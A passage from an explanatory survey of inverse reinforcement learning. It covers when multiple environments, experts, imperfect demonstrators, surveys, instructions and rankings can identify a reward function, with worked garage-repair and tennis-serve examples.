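*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps to choose the environments for demonstrations when the researcher can only pick from a list. The method selects the environment where a demonstration is expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. In one test with 100 random mazes, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a method that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert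 could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that the cells other than the goals were all equally attractive.

In another test, each method learned from 100 demonstrations from sets of ten artificial environments and then planned in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss in any new environment, in hundredths of a unit of reward.

| Source of the demonstrations | Ten environments that differ evenly | Ten environments that differ unevenly |
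|---|---|---|
| One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| All ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Chosen for information | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the environments differ evenly, nearly all the benefit comes from having several of them, so a researcher who can't choose among them loses little. When many are near-copies of each other, most of the observations in an unplanned record are repetitive, though more data can compensate for this. If no available environment reveals some part of the reward, and that part matters in the new environment, an error remains however many demonstrations there are. Villin and colleagues prove that this limit also applies to a researcher who chooses environments well.

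Amin, Jiang and Singh point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that earlier studies with several environments took those environments as given and aimed only to mimic good behaviour in them. Theory about what can be learned about the reward itself from such environments came later.

### What two environments identify

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when two softmax experts with the same reward are enough. Any two rewards that fit one environment differ by shaping terms, βE[h(s′)] − h(s). To fit both environments, the same difference must be a shaping term in each, possibly with different functions h₁ and h₂:

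h₁(s) − β₁ E₁[h₁(s′) | s,a] = h₂(s) − β₂ E₂[h₂(s′) | s,a] for every s and a

Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if this equation holds only when h₁ or h₂ is constant. For such a pair, at most one reward function fits both experts, up to an additive constant.

The two depots satisfy the condition. Replacement leads to a new engine in both, so the equation for replacing a new engine is 0.1h₁(new) = 0.1h₂(new), and the equation for replacing a worn one then gives h₁(worn) = h₂(worn). The subscripts can now go. Keeping a new engine leads to different results in the two depots, so its equation is

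h(new) − 0.9h(worn) = h(new) − 0.45h(new) − 0.45h(worn)

This holds only if h(new) = h(worn). The second depot therefore serves the same purpose as the anchor action. It shows whether replacing a worn engine is worth 2 units less than replacing a new one, which researchers would otherwise have to learn from the supplier. It doesn't show the level of the rewards, so the effect of halving a cost remains unknown.

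In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed how to check the condition in larger problems by computing the rank of a matrix (its number of independent columns). The matrix of equations has one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. The experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, which is 3 in the garage example. Rolland and colleagues also generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all 100 matrices had the required rank of 35.

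The reward is harder to identify in real environments than in random ones, because real environments often contain something that the expert can't influence, such as the weather or the price of fuel. Suppose that the garage manager enjoys months when fuel is cheap. Her decisions don't affect the price, so this enjoyment never shows in her choices at any depot. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward when the state includes such a variable.

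This failure may not matter for prediction, since a pleasure that never affects choices will not affect them in the next depot either. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition, which tests whether every reward that fits the first two environments also leads to the best policy in a third. Their example is a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for outside reasons. The matrix for two versions of the model has a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The two versions still pass the second test for a third version in which productivity varies far more. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), the two versions were enough to identify it exactly. These results come from calculations on a model, not from the records of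 actual firms.

### Environments that differ too little

A rank condition is either met or not, so two environments can meet it while being almost identical. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an expert receives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the expert chooses at random. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect. This difference is enough to meet the rank condition, but the opposite of the true reward also fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. With a finite record, researchers could easily infer the wrong reward. In a third environment, where the expert can choose whether to stay in the state with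 reward 1, the true reward implies staying about 66 per cent of the time and the reversed reward about 36 per cent.

The garage example has the same weakness. If the second depot's engines stayed new only 5 per cent of the time instead of half, the proof above would still work, but the predicted replacement rates for worn engines would be 51.1 per cent under the flat-price reward and 52.5 per cent under the trade-in reward. Separating these rates by 2.8 standard errors would take more than 10,000 decisions instead of 100.

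Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this weakness with an angle. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that leave the expert's policy unaffected. Apart from constants, this set is a line for each depot in the garage example, and the angle between the two lines shows how different the depots are for inferring a reward. The angle is about 12 degrees when the durable engine stays new half the time and about 1 degree when it stays new 5 per cent of the time. In larger problems, the lines become higher-dimensional planes, and θ is the smallest angle between them after setting aside the constants, which they always share.

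If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, planning with it in any new environment loses at most

ε̂ / (c sin²(θ/2)),

where c depends on the problem. Halving a small angle therefore makes the bound about four times worse. The constant makes the guarantee too weak to use as a forecast of the error. With β = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound for softmax experts includes a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The direction of the effect is better supported. In simulations on a windy grid, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour inferred a reward from one expert who faced a north wind and one who faced an east wind. The reward transferred better to a south wind when the winds were stronger and the angle was therefore larger.

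They also prove a counterpart for a single expert, showing that the inferred reward transfers well to environments at a small angle from the recorded one. Applying the first depot's reward to a closely similar depot is therefore safe, but observing an expert there would add little information about that reward.

Transition probabilities estimated from short records can hide the problem. Two identical depots will almost always look slightly different in a sample, so the estimated matrix will pass the rank test even if the true one would fail. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how strongly the solution reacts to small errors, and Rolland and colleagues give a threshold for the estimate that guarantees the true matrix passes too. If the durable engine's chance of staying new is the only uncertain number, it has to be estimated to within about 5 percentage points, which would take about 400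 observations.

### Experts who look ahead different distances

Observing two experts in the same environment can also identify a reward if one cares more about the future. Suppose a second manager in the original garage has a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. She would replace about 37 per cent of worn engines with the flat-price reward and about 22 per cent with the trade-in reward. This separates the two rewards as well as the durable engine does. Rolland and colleagues show that this method works in general if the actions differ enough in where they lead.

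The researchers must know both discount factors, though. If the second manager replaces 22 per cent of worn engines and 3 per cent of new ones, she may have the trade-in reward and a discount factor of 0.5. But a manager with the flat-price reward and a discount factor of about 0.1 would replace the same shares, so the researchers can't learn anything about the trade-in from the comparison unless they know her discount factor.

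*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. Yao and colleagues find that not knowing the discount factors enlarges the set of rewards that fit. Their two algorithms search for a common reward and a separate discount factor for each expert that together reproduce all the policies. The resulting reward can work well in other environments, as they report for several domains, but reproducing the policies can't by itself confirm that the discount factors are right.

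A date in the record sometimes shows how far ahead an expert is looking. If the first manager knows that her depot will close and its engines will be scrapped, only the immediate reward matters in the last month. She would replace 19 per cent of worn engines under the flat-price reward and 4 per cent under the trade-in reward. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be identified up to a constant from a single softmax expert with a known end date, if the reward stays the same until the end, the final value of each state is known and the actions lead to sufficiently varied states. Leases, contracts and retirements might provide such dates, although a manager may care less about her work in her last month.

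### Imperfect experts

So far every expert has followed the softmax rule exactly. An expert who simply makes mistakes can still provide information if researchers know roughly how much reward the mistakes lose.

If replacement is worth 0 and keeping a new engine is worth 1, the record of a manager who keeps every new engine and replaces every worn one allows any reward up to 0.47 for keeping a worn one. Now suppose that an apprentice never replaces anything, and that the owner knows this costs at most 5 units in total compared with the best policy, starting from a worn engine. The best policy earns 4.74 and the apprentice earns ten times the reward b for keeping a worn engine, so

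4.74 − 10b ≤ 5

Keeping a worn engine must therefore be worth at least −0.03. We can infer this lower bound from the apprentice's bad decisions, but not from the perfect manager's decisions.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, credit Poiani and colleagues with showing that imperfect experts shrink the set of possible rewards when there is also an optimal one. Their own method doesn't need an optimal expert:

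1. For each expert, state the most that the expert's behaviour could lose compared with the best policy.
2. Find all the rewards under which the loss stays within that limit.
3. Keep only the rewards that satisfy the limits for all the experts.

If the garage had a manager who replaced every engine every month instead of the perfect manager, and she also earned at most 5 units less than the best policy, b could not exceed 0.5. She would earn nothing, so never replacing an engine could earn at most 5. Together with the apprentice's limit, this would put b between −0.03 and 0.5, almost the same range as before, although neither the apprentice nor this manager comes close to good practice.

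Kim and colleagues prove that adding experts never enlarges the set of compatible reward functions, and that imperfect experts can bring this set close to the one an optimal expert would reveal if they cover enough different behaviour. They also construct cases in which two common alternatives, maximum entropy IRL adjusted for each expert's skill and a method that learns from rankings of experts, keep a fixed error no matter how well the data suit each method. One reason is that likelihood methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever experts do often, including their frequent mistakes. The paper's experiments on grids and on language models agreed with the theory.

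These limits are hard to obtain because a limit on how much the apprentice loses is itself a claim about the reward function, which researchers are trying to find. If the owner wrongly says that the apprentice loses at most 3 units, the method requires b to be at least 0.17, which excludes a true value of 0. Accounts or measured health outcomes could supply reasonable limits for some experts, but only to the extent that they measure what those experts care about.

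Researchers can also be wrong about the kind of mistakes experts make. Suppose the manager of the depot with durable engines has the flat-price reward, but her choices are twice as noisy, with a shock scale of 2. She replaces about 54 per cent of worn engines and 20 per cent of new ones. A researcher who assumes a scale of 1 and looks only at the worn engines would conclude that replacing a worn engine is worth about 1.2 units more than replacing a new one. In fact the two are worth the same, and the researcher has mistaken noise in her choices for a preference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, extend their guarantees to experts who depart from the assumed model, with an additional error that depends on how far from optimal the experts are. These guarantees are reassuring when the departures are small, but they give researchers no way to measure the departures from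 the record.

### Whether the experts want the same things

All the results for several experts assume that the experts share a reward. The theorem by Cao and colleagues provides a partial test of this assumption, because it allows for the case where no single reward fits both experts.

The two depots give four replacement rates, but a shared reward has only three free numbers once the constant is set aside, so one combination of the rates is left over as a check. Suppose the second manager differs from the first only in finding each month with a worn engine 1 unit worse. Under the flat-price reward, she would replace about 85 per cent of worn engines and 7 per cent of new ones. A shared reward that explained the 85 per cent would imply only about 2 per cent for new engines, so enough data would reveal the conflict. The noisy manager would fail the same test, since a shared reward that explained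 her 54 per cent would imply 9 per cent for new engines instead of 20. A failed test does not show whether the managers' tastes differ or the model of their mistakes is wrong.

Other differences in taste pass the test completely. Suppose there is no trade-in and the second manager values a month of keeping a new engine at 4.55 instead of 3.65. She would replace 78 per cent of worn engines and 4 per cent of new ones, exactly as if both managers had the trade-in reward. The researcher would confidently infer a trade-in that doesn't exist. This happens because keeping a new engine is the one action with different consequences in the two depots, so a change in its reward can look like a response to those consequences.

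Selection makes this mistake likely. A manager who especially values having a new engine may have chosen the durable engines for the second depot. The comparison then couldn't detect the taste that made the depots differ. The same could happen if doctors who worry most about side effects chose to work at hospitals with better monitoring. If patients also differ in ways that nobody recorded, even doctors with identical priorities could appear to disagree.

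Following one person over time removes some of these problems. Rolland and colleagues suggest using a single expert whose environment changes while the reward stays fixed. But the same person can have different rewards for different equipment, as Zurcher did for his older and newer buses. Treating the two groups of buses as different environments with a common reward would have ruled out that difference by assumption.

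The expert must also know that the environment has changed. If the first manager receives durable engines but believes that they wear out as before, her replacement rates will not change. The only shared reward that fits both periods is then the log policy, up to a constant. The record would seem to prove that she doesn't care about the condition of her engines in later months, when she just hasn't noticed the improvement. The test of a shared reward would not detect this mistake either.

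The most convincing comparison would therefore use a change that the experts did not choose but had time to learn about, and that altered the results of their actions but not the costs or benefits of taking them. A supplier that switched every depot to the durable engine on the same day would come close. It would help even more if managers sometimes moved between depots. If two managers swapped places and each depot's replacement rate stayed the same, the engines would be the likely cause of the difference in rates. If the rates moved with the managers, the likely cause would be the managers' tastes or beliefs.

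## Surveys, explanations and other written evidence of preferences

Asking managers whether they want different things or merely expect different things is simpler than swapping them between depots. Asking is still an intervention, but written evidence varies in how much of the expert's time it takes. Customer reviews, clinical notes and answers to old surveys already exist, so researchers can use them even if the expert has retired. A new questionnaire requires the expert to be available once. Other methods choose each question based on the last answer, as in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, where a language model interviews people about their preferences. These methods need an expert who will keep answering, which the offline problem rules out.

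Surveys, explanations and other written evidence might each supply information that can't be inferred from the recorded choices, such as the reward for an anchor action or a clinical sign that nobody recorded. They can also show what the expert expected to happen.

### Rewards and forecasts

An expert's choices depend on what she thinks her actions will lead to. Rawat and Rust accordingly describe both DDC and IRL as assuming that people maximise an expected reward given their beliefs. Most methods then estimate the transition probabilities from the record and assume that the expert's forecasts match them. If her forecasts are p̂(s′|s,a) instead, the last step of the anchor calculation becomes

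r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β Σₛ′ p̂(s′|s,a) V(s′)

In the original garage, where a kept engine is always worn next month, the manager's flat-price reward for keeping a new engine is 3.65. Suppose she wrongly believes a new engine has an even chance of staying new if she keeps it. She then expects more future benefit from keeping one, so an immediate reward of 2.92 explains the same choices. We can't tell from the record whether her reward is 3.65 and her forecasts are correct, or her reward is 2.92 and her forecasts are optimistic.

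If the company showed the two managers figures on engine wear, the first would carry on as before, but the second would learn that new engines are a worse investment than she thought. Her replacement rate for worn engines would fall from 50 to about 39 per cent. A company that assumed the managers' forecasts were already correct would expect the figures to have no effect.

A survey could separate them by asking the manager how many of ten new engines, if kept, will still be as good as new next month. The researcher would then replace the recorded frequency in the equation above with the manager's answer. An answer of "five" would lower the estimated reward from 3.65 to 2.92, but the manager may say "five" only because they don't know.

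Two survey questions would be enough for this garage, but the detergent model for Shanghai has 54,000 states, too many to ask about individually. Researchers would have to ask about a few states and assume a pattern for the rest. They would also have to decide how the expert's forecasts would change under a new policy, because a survey taken under the old policy wouldn't measure that change.

### Inferring beliefs when the reward is known

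Sport offers the reverse problem, because researchers can reasonably assume that a player wants to win. In tennis, a server who misses the first serve gets a second, and a server who misses both loses the point. Suppose that a cautious serve lands in 90 per cent of the time and then wins 55 per cent of points, while a risky one lands in 60 per cent of the time and then wins 75 per cent. As a second serve, the cautious one is better:

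cautious: 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495

risky: 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

The risky serve is the better first serve, because a player who misses it still has a 49.5 per cent chance of winning the point on the second serve. Serving this way, the player wins 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.495, or about 65 per cent of points, against 54 per cent with a cautious first serve.

If a player nevertheless uses the risky serve both times, a researcher who didn't know the reward might infer a taste for spectacular shots. A researcher who knows the player only wants to win would infer that she holds a mistaken belief. She may think the risky serve lands in more than 66 per cent of the time, since 0.66 × 0.75 is 0.495. Or she may judge her accuracy correctly but think the serve wins more than 82.5 per cent of points when it lands in. The researcher therefore can't identify her belief just by knowing the reward, and would have the same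 problem inferring the reward from known beliefs.

Researchers disagree about whether professionals make such mistakes. Mark Walker and John Wooders concluded in 2001 that professionals' serve directions were broadly consistent with minimax play, in which servers mix directions so that opponents can't exploit a pattern. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anderson and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Anderson and colleagues tested for minimax play over whole service games instead of single points, and argued that many elite players could win significantly more often with strategies computed by dynamic programming. If these players want only to win, they must misjudge how their serves will fare or fail to work out the best response, and serve directions alone would not show which.

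### Descriptions of what people like

Most written evidence is about tastes rather than forecasts. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compares three ways of representing a person's preferences: a table of which users interacted with which items, free-form text describing each user's preferences, and a short list of features that a language model extracted from the text. The usual method for the interaction table is collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories chose.

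Predictions from text were substantially better than those from collaborative filtering when users had little history, and they remained competitive as histories grew. The list of features kept most of the text's predictive value. Combining all three representations gave the best predictions, so the text and the interactions each contained information missing from the other.

Text probably has this early advantage because people like items for their features. If someone writes that she enjoys slow mysteries, a researcher can infer something about her taste in thousands of books, whereas a purchase is direct evidence about only one. The text suggests which features fₖ(s,a) should have a large weight in the reward function.

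A table of users and items contains single choices, with no sequence of states and no future value. A description of a reader's tastes could help explain her reward for one episode of a serial, but separating that reward from her wish to know the ending would still require the order of her decisions, a discount factor and an anchor.

Where no suitable text exists, collecting it can be quick. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) reports a survey in which 153 people described the films they liked and disliked. They took a median of 67 seconds to describe their likes and 38 seconds to describe their dislikes. They also listed five films they liked and five they disliked, and each list took nearly three minutes. The descriptions and the lists led to recommendations of similar quality.

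Turning text into numbers can lose the preference it expresses. The standard tools, called embeddings, place texts with similar meanings close together, but Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) point out that texts can be similar in meaning without agreeing. For example, "raise the fuel tax" and "don't raise the fuel tax" have nearly the same subject matter, so an embedding could put them close together even though their writers want opposite things.

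### Instructions alongside demonstrations

Cruz and colleagues' text concerns general tastes. An instruction that accompanies a particular demonstration can be more specific. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use such instructions to teach a robot arm to hand over a mug of coffee on a table with a laptop and a person nearby. If a demonstrator steers the mug around the laptop, she may want to protect the laptop, stay close to the person or both. "Stay away" is ambiguous too, but together with the detour it probably means the laptop. The method has three steps:

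1. Give a language model the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same endpoints, and ask for a clearer instruction that would explain the difference.
2. Ask a language model which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. Set mⱼ = 1 for those that matter and mⱼ = 0 for the rest.
3. Train a neural network that calculates a reward from the scene and the instruction. Training makes the demonstrations likely under maximum entropy IRL and penalises the reward for depending on irrelevant numbers.

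The penalty for each scene s is

λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same scene with a random change to number j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the person's position is marked as irrelevant but moving the person changes the reward, the penalty rises.

Hwang and colleagues simulated people whose preferences they drew from a set of 242, using 40 preferences for training and 30 for testing. They checked how often the inferred reward picked the better of two new paths. An earlier method, which uses an instruction only as an extra input to the network, needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as Hwang and colleagues' method.

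The language model clarified 76.4 per cent of ambiguous instructions correctly. Clarifying the instructions raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53 to 71 per cent. Hwang and colleagues write that clarification improved every measure, but the share of relevant numbers that the model marked fell slightly, from 91 to 88 per cent.

The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot. Paths chosen with the inferred reward lost 45 per cent less true reward than paths chosen with the earlier method.

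The instruction limits what the reward can depend on, as did Rust's decision to make running costs a simple function of mileage. The method also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. This assumption, more than any instruction, excludes most shaping terms, and it was too strong for the garage.

None of these tests involved people who were wrong about what they wanted. The simulated instructions came from the true rewards, and on the real robot two experts demonstrated preferences they had been given. The results therefore show that language models can cope with vague instructions, but the tests did not cover false ones.

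### Reasons that choices can test

A researcher can learn more from explanations than from instructions, but people usually explain a decision after making it, when they may have forgotten the real reason. One remedy is to treat each explanation as a hypothesis. A Russian news report, Rambler's *Искусственный интеллект помог ученым понять логику человеческих решений* ("Artificial intelligence has helped scientists understand the logic of human decisions"), describes a study that did this. The researchers collected participants' explanations of their choices and used language models to extract the main reasons, such as seeking the largest gain or avoiding big losses. They then tested these reasons with mathematical models.

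Suppose someone turns down a guaranteed 40 dollars for a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars, and explains that she always chooses the option with the largest possible gain. Someone who maximises the average payoff would make the same choice, since the gamble pays 50 dollars on average. If the chance of winning falls to 1 per cent, someone maximising the average payoff would take the 40 dollars, but she would contradict her explanation by doing so.

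The study found that people changed strategies depending on the structure of the problem, the information they had and the context. The report gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how well the extracted reasons predicted choices. If the finding holds for experts at work, a single set of reward weights will be wrong in some states. In a record without dates, a manager who avoids breakdowns in winter and saves money in summer would look like a manager with average priorities who chose inconsistently. The researcher could learn from her explanations that the state should include the season.

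### What rankings show that pairs cannot

The derivation of the softmax rule assumed that the shocks to different actions are independent, but they won't be if two actions share a hidden attraction. Suppose a shop sells two crime novels and a romance. Readers who love one crime novel tend to love the other, but for any two of the three books, half the readers prefer each.

If readers' values for a romance and two crime novels follow normal distributions with equal means and variances, and the values for the two crime novels have a correlation of 0.9, about 45 per cent of readers rank the romance first, 45 per cent rank it last and 10 per cent rank it in the middle. Without the correlation, each share would be a third. Readers split 50:50 on every pair of books in both cases, so pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the correlation.

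The difference matters when one of the crime novels sells out. With the correlation, about 82 per cent of the readers who wanted it would buy the other, but a softmax model fitted to the paired comparisons predicts that only half would.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that this is a general problem. They study the probit model, in which the values of the options follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Two-way comparisons reveal only

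P(i preferred to j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(Σᵢᵢ + Σⱼⱼ − 2Σᵢⱼ) )

With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same choice probabilities for each pair. Rankings of three options identify both the means and the covariances, once the researcher fixes the overall level and scale. *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* (Nadis, 2026) traces models of this type to a 1927 paper by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone and reports that researchers have largely estimated them from paired comparisons ever since.

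A researcher can work out what share of people hold a given ranking of three items without asking anyone to write out a full ranking. The share who rank i first, j second and k third equals the share who prefer j to k, minus the share who choose j from all three. In the bookshop, 50 per cent prefer the second crime novel to the romance and 27.5 per cent choose it from all three, so 22.5 per cent rank the first crime novel first, the second crime novel second and the romance third. A shop that sometimes runs out of a book may already have both figures. A researcher can also turn old star ratings into rankings, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues did with data from Netflix and MovieLens.

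All the rewards that fit a softmax expert's record give the same prediction about what happens when an option disappears, but this earlier result holds only because the model assumes independent shocks. If the expert always had the same options, the record can't be used to test that assumption.

The practical gain so far is small. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues took six items that a person had ranked or rated, used four as context and predicted which of the other two the person preferred. In simulations with strong correlations and equal means, three-way data raised accuracy from 50 to 79 per cent. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, the model with correlations had the same median accuracy as the softmax model in 14 of 16 tests, was 1 percentage point less accurate in one and was 2 points more accurate in the other. The models differed on the best two kinds of sushi to offer. Under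 the softmax model, these were fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to the same people. Under the model with correlations, they were ordinary tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion.

Their guarantee for finite samples is also weak. The number of rankings it requires grows as γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three items, so halving γ multiplies that number by nearly 17 million. The bound grows at close to the best possible rate with the number of items and the desired accuracy, but it doesn't help decide how many people to survey.

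### When answers and actions disagree

The main objection to all this evidence is that people misreport their preferences or make up reasons afterwards. Economists have traditionally preferred choices to survey answers, partly because people bear the consequences of a wrong choice but usually face none for a wrong answer.

Sandholtz and colleagues measured such a gap directly. They asked eight players in a college tennis team to pick the best targets for four kinds of serve, and marked the targets on the court with silver tape. The players then hit 567 serves at them. In 57 of 64 combinations of player, target and first or second serve, the stated target was riskier (closer to the lines) than the centre of the actual serves.

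The actual serves were also closer to the best targets that Sandholtz and colleagues calculated from each player's accuracy, though they too were riskier than those targets in 44 of the 64 combinations. Relying on the stated targets would have made the players seem much more reckless than they were. The gap was largest for second serves, perhaps because the players had said they would aim at the same spots for both serves but in practice allowed for the consequences of a second miss.

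The sample is small, with about nine serves per combination, and some players heard their teammates choose. The bounce marks also cannot show whether the players aimed somewhere other than the tape or tended to miss it in the same direction. But the targets were in plain view and the players had chosen them minutes earlier, so vague questions and poor memory are unlikely explanations.

Behaviour isn't always a better guide than stated preferences, because people may click on news that they would rather not see. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) therefore compares the sources that young adults engage with on social media with how they divide a budget of coins among those sources. If the two differ, the clicks may reflect a lapse of self-control and the coins may reflect what the person wants. Alternatively, the coins may reflect what the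 person would like others to think they want.

One reply to the objection is that researchers can use each source to correct the other. Suppose that the garage has the trade-in reward (5.45 for keeping a new engine, 1.25 for keeping a worn one and −2 for replacing a worn one). In a survey, the manager exaggerates everything by a factor of two and answers 10.9, 2.5 and −4. A researcher who took only the −4 from the survey, as an anchor, would calculate 7.25 and 1.05 for the other two rewards. These conflict with her answers of 10.9 and 2.5. If x is the value of replacing a worn engine, her recorded choices require that

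r(new, keep) = 3.65 − 0.9x

r(worn, keep) = 1.45 + 0.1x

Her answers satisfy both equations only after the researcher divides them by two, which gives the true rewards. (If she had answered in dollars, the same step would have converted them into units of the shocks' scale.)

Masked IRL has a similar safeguard. It penalises dependence on numbers marked irrelevant instead of deleting them, so the demonstrations can override a wrong mark. A version that deleted those numbers did poorly when a language model supplied the marks, and fell further behind as the number of demonstrations grew.

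The correction works only for errors that conflict with the choices. If the manager answers 6.35, 1.15 and −3, both equations hold with x = −3, and nothing in the record shows that the trade-in is really worth −2. Researchers use a survey to get the number that the choices leave open, so they cannot check that number against the choices, but they could check it against the supplier's price list.
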